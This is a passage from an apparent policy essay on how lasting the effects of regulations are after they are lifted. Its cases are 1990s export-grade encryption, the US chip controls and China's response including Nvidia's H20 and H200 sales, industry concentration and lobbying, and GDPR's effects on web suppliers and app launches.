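In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data to keep it private. Companies could sell software abroad only if it used short keys, which protected ordinary users reasonably well but were weak enough for the American government to break. A web server might have to connect to a browser in any country, so programmers built both strong and weak methods into the software that secures web connections. The government had relaxed the restrictions by 2000, but the weak methods stayed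 in the software.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let an eavesdropper force a supposedly secure connection to use weak export-grade encryption from the 1990s. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted this encryption, as did 9.6% of the million most popular sites. Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) described a related flaw, Logjam, which initially affected 8.4% of the top million sites and 3.4% of servers with browser-trusted certificates. In 2016 researchers found another flaw, rooted in an even older system that also included export-grade encryption, and a third of all secure web servers were vulnerable to it.

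The export rules explain why software included deliberately weakened encryption, which hardly anyone would otherwise have wanted, but they do not explain everything that went wrong. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, notes that FREAK also depended on programming errors, and that administrators believed they should support every old method so that no visitor lost access. Most servers running in 2015 were probably set up long after 2000, and their owners had inherited the weak methods through default settings and old code, often without knowing it.

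Weak encryption lasted because leaving it switched on took almost no effort or money and seemed harmless. Nobody had invested in it as a substitute for anything, and no company needed it to earn money. Once owners learned of the danger, many removed it quickly. The share of trusted servers that accepted the weak method fell from 36.7% to 6.5% in a week, and to 1.8% by March 2016. Among the most popular sites, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5% in the same week. Owners could have removed it fifteen years earlier, with little effort or expense, if anyone had listed what the rules had required and asked for its removal.

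### When a substitute outlasts the control

Solbrain and Molycorp both invested heavily in plants that a foreign government's controls had made attractive, so sunk investment alone does not explain why Solbrain thrived and Molycorp failed. Timing helps explain the difference. Solbrain had its plant ready within a year, then sold to South Korean chipmakers for three more years while Japanese competitors still faced the controls. Molycorp's plant was ready after the price spike had passed. A control is more likely to create a lasting rival if it stays in force and remains effective for longer than the rival needs to build a plant and learn to run it.

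Buyers make investments too. A chipmaker has to test a new supplier's chemical before using it in production, because small impurities can spoil chips, and it would have to test again to switch back. As in the trade model of firms that stay in a foreign market after the dollar falls, the need to test favours whichever supplier is already in place. It helped South Korean producers in hydrogen fluoride, because their product was as pure as Japan's, but worked against them in photoresist, where Japanese suppliers were in place and had the better product.

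A substitute can survive even if it costs more than the original, as long as buyers regard the difference as insurance. Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor at South Korea's Inha University, said in 2023 that companies had been paying 110 or 120 won for materials that could have cost them 100. Judging by the 2022 figures and the decline since 2018, South Korea imported about $67 million of Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2018. A 20% premium on that amount would be about $13 million a year, far less than a stopped production line would cost Samsung or SK Hynix. Rare earths are also a small part of the cost of a car or wind turbine, but their users are spread across many industries, and each could hope that others would pay to keep a mine open in California.

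Governments can pay instead, as Japan's did for Lynas. In South Korea, President Moon Jae-in promoted domestic production when the controls began. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, settled the dispute with Japan but kept the policy, and set a target of raising the domestic share of materials and parts from 30% in 2022 to 50% by 2030. Continued support after a control is lifted is a better sign that a substitute will last than the size of the first subsidy.

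The effect of buyers' fear that a control will return is harder to isolate, because the buyers who feared it most usually had other reasons to stay with their new suppliers. Customers for ITAR-free satellites had this fear, but the makers had no real replacement for American parts, and the satellites disappeared, although the "ITAR-free" slogan remained in use. Fear seems to matter most when a substitute is nearly good enough and somebody is prepared to pay to close the remaining gap. South Korean photoresist is in that position, as are Chinese AI chips, which have far more state funding.

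## China's chip market after the United States loosened its controls

The United States loosened its controls on AI chips for China twice in 2025. In July it promised licences for Nvidia's H20, and in December it moved to allow sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful. Nvidia expected large sales both times but made few, because the Chinese government had begun to restrict purchases it had earlier left to companies. How far the controls can be undone depends on whether Beijing keeps those restrictions or drops them in its next round of trade talks.

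### The sales record

In 2024, when exporters needed no licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of them for $12 billion to $15 billion, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Demand rose in January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released AI models that ran well on the chip. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April 2025, although a new licence requirement applied for the last eighteen days.

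After American officials promised licences in July, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that the H20 could bring in $2 billion to $5 billion a quarter (Observer's *Jensen Huang Wins Big*, 2025). By then Chinese officials were pressing companies, particularly those with ties to the state, to stop buying Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2025). The officials suspected that the H20 had hidden features such as tracking, and sent notices asking companies to justify buying Nvidia hardware over Chinese alternatives (The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks*, 2025). Nvidia earned about $60 million from the H20 under the new licences, roughly 1% of what it had sold in a single quarter before. In September the Chinese internet regulator went further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another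 chip that Nvidia had adapted to the American rules (The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*).

The H200 attracted far more orders. Chinese technology companies asked for more than two million, at around $27,000 each, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock (ServerNews, *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*). Chinese officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they needed (Business Day, *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips*, 2025). One proposal would have required companies to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s (Business Standard, *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, 2025). Months passed without approval for large purchases, and by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s in China.

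American licensing also limited sales. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship, according to House committee records described in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were cleared for everything they had requested, while Alibaba was cleared for 75,000 of roughly 950,000, as Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reported. But the approved chips were not being shipped, so China's restrictions were the tighter limit.

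Deliveries began over the summer. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and the H20. Its August forecast had assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would pay for about 90,000 H200s. That is consistent with a report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, while about 600,000 more waited in Hong Kong.

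Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced the end of these shipments on 17 November (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Nvidia's long-time chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a few days earlier after a scandal that raised American fears of Chinese spying, which Beijing denies. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026).

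| Period | American position | Chinese position | Nvidia's sales of these chips to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to April 2025 | No licence needed for the H20 until 9 April | Companies buy freely | $4.6 billion |
| Quarter to July 2025 | Licence required, then promised | Companies buy other chips | None |
| From August 2025 | Licences granted for some H20s | Officials discourage purchases | About $60 million |
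| December 2025 to mid-May 2026 | H200 allowed case by case | No large purchases approved | No H200s |
| Quarter to July 2026 | The same | Small quantities allowed | Under 1% of data-centre revenue |
| Quarter to October 2026 | The same | Small quantities allowed | $2.4 billion, or 2.2% of data-centre revenue |
| From 17 November 2026 | The same, with new limits on rented chips | Large imports still blocked | Nvidia has stopped shipping |

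The measure used for the Brazilian electricity programme gives a rough estimate of how much of the April 2025 licence requirement's effect persisted after the loosening. Just before and as the requirement took effect, the H20 brought in about 12% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Under the requirement it brought in nothing, and in the best quarter after the loosening China brought in 2.2%. If China would otherwise have kept its 12% share, about four fifths of the effect persisted. If Chinese companies would have gone on spending $4.6 billion a quarter, about half persisted. They would almost certainly have spent more than that, but perhaps not enough to keep China's share at 12%, because much of Nvidia's growth came from a boom in American data centres. Both estimates leave out the earlier effects of the 2022 and 2023 controls.

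### A third of the market or none of it

In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from about 95% to zero, according to Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China’s AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025). In June 2026 Brookings wrote that American chip companies had "exactly zero market share" in China and no prospect of regaining their position. But the market research company IDC found that Nvidia was still the largest supplier in the first half of 2026.

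According to IDC figures published in The Standard (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators (chips specialised for training and running AI models) in China between January and June. That was 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Nvidia held 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, and held 28%. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

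Calculating back from IDC's growth rates gives Nvidia shipments of about 1.2 million units in the first half of 2025, roughly 64% of a market of 1.9 million. Nvidia's half-year shipments then fell by about 530,000 units. Huawei's growth offset about half of that drop, and other suppliers offset the rest. The market grew by only about 5%.

The two accounts mostly describe different things. IDC counted units of every kind and did not specify which Nvidia products it included, or whether it included smuggled chips. Very few of the 678,000 can have been newly licensed chips. In the quarter to July, those chips brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or less than $1 billion, which would pay for fewer than 40,000 H200s. The rest were probably weaker cards that need no licence, smuggled chips, or older stock that distributors still held. Huang was describing the advanced data-centre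 chips that Nvidia sells openly, for which his figure of zero was close to accurate at the time.

The Brookings commentary appeared before the summer deliveries. Within five months, Nvidia had reported $2.4 billion in sales that could not have happened if the commentary had been right. Huang had a commercial reason to stress how much Nvidia had lost, because the loss was the main argument for looser controls.

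Neither units nor revenue measures computing power. A workstation card and an H200 with several times its capacity each count as one unit. According to Counterpoint Research, Huawei's best chip in late 2025, the 910C, had about 76% of the H200's processing performance and two thirds of its memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that American-designed chips would supply about 65% of China's computing capacity in 2027, according to ServerNews. That projection includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia's licensed revenue is the best measure of whether loosening the controls restored trade, but a poor measure of how much Chinese companies still depend on American technology.

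### What companies wanted

Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in August 2025, and the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. If Chinese buyers had rejected these chips for being outdated, the low sales would be weak evidence of the lasting effect of controls. Companies should then have been indifferent to both chips and to anything weaker.

By the end of October 2026, unofficial dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. That month The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a workstation product weaker than the H200. Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million, and Nvidia warned partners that they might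 receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. The companies had at first shown little interest in weaker cards because they hoped Washington would loosen its rules, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nvidia*. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance also sent edits to the conditions that American officials planned to attach to H200 sales, which suggests that they wanted the chip.

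The age of the chips may still have influenced officials. In August 2025 Fortune wrote that Chinese chipmakers might soon offer better chips than Nvidia could legally sell in China, so the government gave up little by turning away the H20. But officials also blocked the H200 in bulk, even though it was better than any Chinese chip.

Chinese companies that could not import enough chips rented them abroad. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and others trained more of their models in South-East Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese operators, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips. Training abroad was still growing in November 2025, four months after Washington agreed to license the H20 again. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI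 Lead* estimates that a year later rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the power suitable for training the most advanced models. These estimates are rough, since ChinaTalk had put the overall share above a third in April.

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where they would not have needed Beijing's permission to import them. The Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision. Researchers have found numerical traces of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in leading Chinese models. Washington has never allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the developers must have rented the chips or bought smuggled ones.

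Chinese companies' reaction to the American data-centre rule of November 2026, which restricts this renting, shows how much they relied on the practice. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, and Alibaba warned that it could affect plans for data centres abroad. Tencent expected delays in training its next model but little harm to its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*).

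H200 sales therefore mostly reflect what Chinese officials allowed. If officials had left the decision to companies, Nvidia would probably have regained much of its business in chips for training models, and perhaps some in chips for inference, the running of finished models.

### Why officials refused

Two explanations for the refusal have different implications for whether it will last. One is that Chinese officials no longer trust American supply. Brookings argues that they learned from the H20 that Washington could cut off a chip after Chinese developers had built on it. Hsu makes the same argument about Chinese companies in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*. In July 2025, Zhang Guobin, who founded a Chinese electronics website, was already saying that abrupt changes in American policy made it hard to know how long the H20 opening would last (CBS News'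 *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light*). The other explanation is that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and the controls gave it an opportunity to press companies into buying Chinese chips.

If Chinese officials refuse American chips because they distrust the supply, the refusals should have begun after a cut-off, and a credible American guarantee should make officials more willing to accept them. If they refuse because of an older desire for self-sufficiency, they can be expected to block imports wherever a Chinese product is adequate, whatever Washington does, and a guarantee would change little.

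The timing supports distrust as the explanation. For two and a half years after the first controls, Chinese companies bought the weakened chips that Nvidia made for them, and officials did not stop them. The notices about the H20 came four months after Washington abruptly cut off sales of the chip. Tencent had reacted similarly in November 2023, a month after the United States tightened its thresholds, when Lau said the company would look for a Chinese source of training chips, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*.

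Other things had changed by August 2025, however. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to track AI chips, and Fortune links Chinese security concerns to American discussion of back doors and kill switches. Those concerns might persist even if Washington guaranteed supply. Huawei could also make more chips than in 2023, so China gave up less by refusing Nvidia's.

Officials' choice of which chips to allow is better explained by a goal of self-sufficiency. In July 2026 they reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese processors for inference. This let in foreign chips where Chinese ones were weakest and favored Chinese ones where they were good enough. There is also a precedent unrelated to export controls. In the early 2000s, according to Brookings, Chinese authorities refused to let Visa and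 Mastercard process domestic payments while the Chinese network UnionPay was still inferior. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012 but did not license Mastercard until 2020, by which time UnionPay had caught up.

The July policy is also consistent with distrust, since a government that feared another cut-off would ration imports in the same way. The aim probably predated the controls, which advanced it mainly by giving Chinese chipmakers customers. Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI models, and none of the three wants to depend on a rival for chips. While they could buy all the Nvidia chips they needed, they had little reason to use Huawei's chips and so help it improve them. The controls gave them a reason, and officials added pressure.

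Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, writes that the controls have "demonstrably accelerated" China's development of alternatives. This is plausible, but it can't be demonstrated without a comparison group, and controls on a whole country leave none. The controls also had opposing effects. Limits on chips created demand for Huawei's products, while limits on manufacturing equipment and memory held back how many it could make. If Washington lifted every control, Chinese companies could buy better chips and Huawei could make better ones. Huawei, a rival that the chip controls helped create, would then grow faster, at least in how much it could produce.

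### How many chips Chinese factories can make

The research group Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have less than 4% of the processing power of the chips Nvidia ships worldwide. ServerNews reported that Huawei's main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. American and allied restrictions also prevent SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

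Huawei is trying to work around this by linking thousands of weaker chips into large systems and by stacking circuits instead of shrinking them. It says more than 1,000 of the large systems are in use. It forecasts that the stacked design will match a 1.4-nanometre chip from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by 2031. It has also brought forward its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters, to early 2027. These are Huawei's own plans, and a delay in memory supply could disrupt them.

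Some of the Chinese alternatives also depend on foreign factories. After the November rule tightened checks on chip factories, TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to ChinaTalk, though it is unclear how many of those chips were for data centres. IDC counts Baidu-designed chips as Chinese wherever they are made. Market shares counted this way can therefore overstate how well Chinese suppliers would withstand further tightening.

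The shortage is severe enough that dealers can triple the price of an H200 server in a year, so Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Its rising sales so far reflect its production capacity more than customer loyalty. Imports would take orders away from Huawei only once Chinese factories could meet demand. For now, the danger for Beijing is probably that imports slow the effort to adapt software to Chinese chips, as Triolo argues in a passage that Brookings quotes.

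### Moving software from one chip to another

Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools. CUDA includes ready-made routines, designed for Nvidia's chips, for the operations used in training a model, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. To move these programs to Huawei's Ascend chips, engineers have to replace the routines with Huawei's equivalents, write their own where none exists, check that the results still match, and adjust how the chips share data.

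Switching to a new chip is easier for inference than for training. A company that runs one finished model can tune it once for the new chip and then use it millions of times. Training can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, a fault in a few of them can interrupt the run, and researchers keep changing the code. DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, are working with Huawei on systems for its processors. IDC's figures show the same division between inference and training. Shipments of graphics processors, the type most used for training, fell by 26% in the first half of 2026, while shipments of other accelerators, many of them for inference, rose by nearly 80%.

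Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what it costs to convert software to a different chip. The cost matters less to companies that spend more on chips. ByteDance reportedly planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it. If converting its software cost, for illustration, $200 million, a chip that did the same work for 2% less would repay that within a year. A start-up that spent $100 million a year on chips and needed $20 million for the conversion would need a chip 20% cheaper to recover the cost as fast. The largest buyers, who account for most of the demand, could therefore afford to switch in either direction.

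Switching costs currently favour Nvidia. Most Chinese companies still train on its chips, at home or abroad, so they have working CUDA programs and engineers who know them. A company that has added a version for Ascend could return to Nvidia for almost nothing. It would face the full cost only if it had stopped maintaining its CUDA version and its engineers no longer worked with CUDA, much as a company that scraps a compliance system must pay to rebuild it.

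The November rule may bring that point closer. A company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia has a reason to keep its CUDA programs up to date, even if officials at home tell it to use Huawei's chips. If it loses the rented chips and its Nvidia chips in China wear out, it no longer has that reason. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the gap between major releases by the developer Moonshot could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all overseas computing power. In the short run, this is the delay American officials want. But if the rule worked for several years, it would also push Chinese companies to build around Chinese chips more than the earlier rules did.

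### What could still be reversed

Beijing can change its import restrictions quickly. The H200s in Hong Kong could reach mainland data centres within weeks of an approval, and officials have already let some through. Both governments are still negotiating. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, their trade truce needs an extension by 10 January 2027, and China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the latest American rules (NDTV). Nvidia's halt is even easier to reverse because it is one company's decision. Huang told Congress on 1 December that the United States is stronger when its companies compete, within limits set for security (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

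Even full approval would probably not restore Nvidia's old position. In December 2025 Counterpoint Research expected it to regain between 10% and 25% of the market, depending on what officials allowed. Huawei now ships nearly twice as many chips as it did in early 2025, and it would keep its designs, production experience and trained engineers if Washington lifted the controls. Chinese companies would also remember the H20. The United States could offer firmer guarantees, but each new restriction makes such guarantees harder to believe, and Chinese companies would have good reason to keep a second supplier even if Nvidia's chips were better and cheaper.

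None of this is strictly irreversible yet, since Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips and know how to use them. The UnionPay case shows how a temporary ban can have a permanent effect, because opening the market mattered much less once the domestic network had caught up. If Huawei's chips become good enough for training while imports remain restricted, approving Nvidia's chips later would likewise matter much less.

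Evidence from the next year or two should help show whether China's refusal of American chips is a policy it could reverse or a lasting change. One test is the RTX PRO 5500, which performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D that the Chinese regulator made companies give up in 2025. If officials allow millions of the new cards, which companies want mainly for inference, they were willing to revise the earlier refusal. Blocking the cards would mean that protecting Chinese suppliers matters more to officials than relieving the present chip shortage.

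A second sign is the price of smuggled and resold Nvidia chips. As long as it stays far above the official price, Chinese chips are not a full substitute, and companies would buy American ones if they could. If the price fell without a rise in imports or a drop in demand, that would suggest Chinese chips had caught up.

Training is the hardest test for China's chip industry. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Lin that the benchmark to watch is how well Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, and companies still choose them after Beijing allows Nvidia's chips in, the controls will have had an effect that no American licensing decision could undo.

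## How industry concentration affects whether rules can be undone

Washington can change its chip controls quickly partly because so few companies make the chips. In April 2025 the Commerce Department cut off the strongest AI chips that China could still buy by requiring licences for two companies' chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, "and their equivalents", a department spokesperson said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). AMD expected charges of up to about $800 million. The later opening for Nvidia's H200, a single company's product, began with a social media post by Trump.

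Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. It makes some rules easier to impose and to lift, but it also gives those firms a strong influence over whether either happens. Rules can also increase concentration by driving out companies that do not come back after a repeal.

### A few companies to instruct

Officials who want to regulate advanced chips need to deal with only a handful of companies. Nvidia leads in chip design, TSMC manufactures its chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had agreements to get computing power from large American cloud companies, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). A rule for those cloud companies would therefore reach most of the start-ups too. Heim and his co-authors warn that the same concentration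 invites regulatory capture, in which companies bend a regulator to their own interests, and abuse of power by officials.

When a rule covers thousands of companies, each decides separately how to respond to its repeal, so the industry changes gradually, as in the model of compliance systems. If one company holds nearly the whole market, its decision determines whether nearly all of the rule's effect persists or almost none. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s in November 2026 affected its licensed sales much as a ban would have, although American licensing policy had not changed.

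The situation is similar for chipmaking machines, except that the companies are foreign. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would press the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict equipment sales to China, and would direct the administration to impose controls on foreign companies after a period of negotiation. An earlier draft barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. The current version lets them do so with American permission, a change that Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland calls a small win for the equipment makers. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. Because these machines need regular maintenance, requiring permission to service them would give officials some control over equipment sold years ago, and they could loosen or tighten that control one licence at a time.

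### Nvidia's influence in Washington

Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule from the day the Biden administration announced it and called it a "regulatory morass" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*). The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule four months later. Newsday linked the approval of H200 sales to Jensen Huang's growing power and his close relationship with the president.

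The clearest case of lobbying concerns the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced AI chips before Nvidia and its competitors could sell them to China. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, backed by the White House, that removed the bill from the annual defence legislation. The bill's main sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks of Indiana, told Huang at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. That would be about a tenth of one percent of what Nvidia earned from the H20 in one quarter. A company with so much at stake can pay for a campaign alone, while companies in a fragmented industry may each wait for the others to pay.

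The White House, like Nvidia, opposed the GAIN AI Act, so the bill's defeat does not show what Nvidia could have achieved without White House support. A similar requirement appeared soon afterwards in the H200 rule, which requires that exports not delay American orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security can remove that requirement by itself, whereas only Congress could have repealed the act.

Small companies can also win favourable rules if they organise. *Transforming the Structure of Network Interconnection and Transport* (2000), by the economist Douglas Galbi, gives the example of about 1,400 small, independent US telephone companies that had formed effective associations. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 classed every sufficiently small local telephone company as "rural", wherever it was, and rural companies received special regulatory benefits.

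Nvidia's position changed in late 2026, after reports that its chips had reached China through a customer in Singapore and that Huang had a relationship with one of that customer's executives. On 30 November, the day before Huang first faced members of Congress, the company said it had "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips, and how many, could go to countries of concern (Mint, *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*). Moran's (2026) *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* reports that Nvidia also supported priority access to its advanced chips for the United States and its allies, which is close to the purpose of the GAIN AI Act. Three days later, Banks asked Huang why he now favoured what the company had fought. Huang replied that he did not recall calling the bill "detrimental" and did not know its details.

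Nvidia loses little revenue by taking the new position while Beijing blocks most imports of its chips, and it had already told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia also needed goodwill from Congress when it made the statement. Both conditions could change, so the statement is weak evidence that Nvidia will accept limits permanently.

Congress still moved towards tighter controls. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang that he did not care "how indispensable you or others think you are" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Shortly before the hearing, Scott had agreed to add the Match Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Nvidia had got a single bill removed from the previous year's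 package. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least eighteen months.

Part of Nvidia's new position could make a control last longer. The November rule has an uncertain legal basis, and Nvidia would have been a natural company to challenge it in court, having said in July that limits on rented computing power could have a material impact on its business. It now supports legislation to give the rule explicit authority, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Foreign data centres could still sue, but they have less money and less influence in Washington.

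### A fixed cost falls hardest on small companies

Many compliance costs depend little on a company's size. A safety policy takes about as long to write for a thousand customers as for a million. If compliance costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 0.1% for one that earns $1 billion.

Suppose four companies share a market worth $100 million a year, with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The smallest makes a yearly profit of $0.8 million. A rule that costs each company $1 million a year turns that into a loss of $0.2 million, and the company closes. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares, measures the effect on concentration. It ranges from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. American merger guidelines issued in 2010 treated a market above 2,500 as highly concentrated.

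| Situation | Market shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| The smallest company closes and the others split its customers in proportion to their size | 44.4, 33.3, 22.2 | 3,580 |
| The smallest company closes and all its customers go to the largest | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 |
| After repeal, a new company wins 2% from the others in the second row | 43.6, 32.7, 21.8, 2 | 3,442 |

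After repeal, a new company no longer has to pay the $1 million, but it still has to build a product and win customers from companies that have had them for years. If this costs $6 million and investors want a 15% return, the new company must expect to earn $0.9 million a year. The old one earned $0.8 million, which was enough to keep it open but would not be enough to start it again. Nobody enters in this example, so the rule's whole effect on concentration persists. If a new company did win 2% of the market, about three quarters of the effect would persist, by the measure used for the Brazilian electricity programme.

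By then, the lost company's founders and engineers may work for its former rivals, which makes a return even harder. Officials who plan to lift a rule once a market becomes competitive may therefore wait a long time, because the rule itself can hold back competition. Galbi made this point about telephone regulation.

The example assumes that the smallest company pays the full cost, but legislators often exempt small companies. Congress exempted them from the outside audit of internal controls, and California's extra duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Such a rule may slow the leaders instead, although it also gives a company just below the threshold a reason not to grow.

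### Website suppliers under Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on regulation and concentration in digital markets comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and share personal data. The EU passed it in 2016, and it became enforceable on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The law is still in force, so studies can show how it changed the market but not what happens after repeal.

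*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) covers the outside suppliers that websites use for tasks such as selling advertising, counting visitors and hosting videos. A visitor's browser contacts each supplier when a page loads, so software can record which ones a site uses. The researchers scanned more than 27,000 popular websites fourteen times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made them look like a visitor from France.

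One week after enforcement began, the average site used 12.4 suppliers, down from 14.5. Sites mostly dropped the smaller ones, and the concentration index for the whole market rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising, the service that regulators watched most closely, it rose by 25%. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration fell by 6% when they left out suppliers owned by Google and Facebook, so those two companies accounted for the whole increase.

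The increase mostly faded. By the end of 2018 the index for the whole market was only 0.6% above its starting level, while advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. About a quarter of the initial rise in advertising remained after six months, although the law had not changed. Weak enforcement may be one reason. Regulators criticised the industry's practices but did not impose major fines on it until the end of 2020, so websites may have cut suppliers because they feared penalties and brought them back when none came.

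The later figures are less reliable than the early ones. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before enforcement, and they had no comparison group because the law also covers foreign websites that target Europeans. The number of suppliers per site had been growing by about 6% a year, so some of the recovery would have happened anyway. Their index also counts only how many sites use each supplier, not revenue or prices. The sharp change within a few days is convincing evidence of an effect, but the data are not enough to determine how much of it lasted.

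By contrast, websites' use of privacy compliance tools more than doubled by the end of 2018, from a very low level, and the concentration index for that small market rose from 3,825 to 5,985. If AI auditing develops in the same way, a repeal could threaten the one or two firms that do most of the auditing. The audit firm in the earlier example needed 60 clients to break even, which is more than the number of companies that train the most advanced models.

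### Apps that developers never released

Even a temporary rise in concentration can leave a gap if new companies do not start while the rule is in force. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut the number of new ones by 47%.

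The apps that disappeared mattered less than the ones that developers never released. Established developers know how much an app earns and withdraw it only if it earns too little to justify the cost of compliance, so most of the withdrawn apps had few users. Developers with a new idea cannot know whether it will succeed, so the extra cost stops some future successes along with the failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as sharply as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues modeled users' choices and developers' decisions about when to enter the market, and they estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by 32%.

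They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey did not include developers who had left the business.

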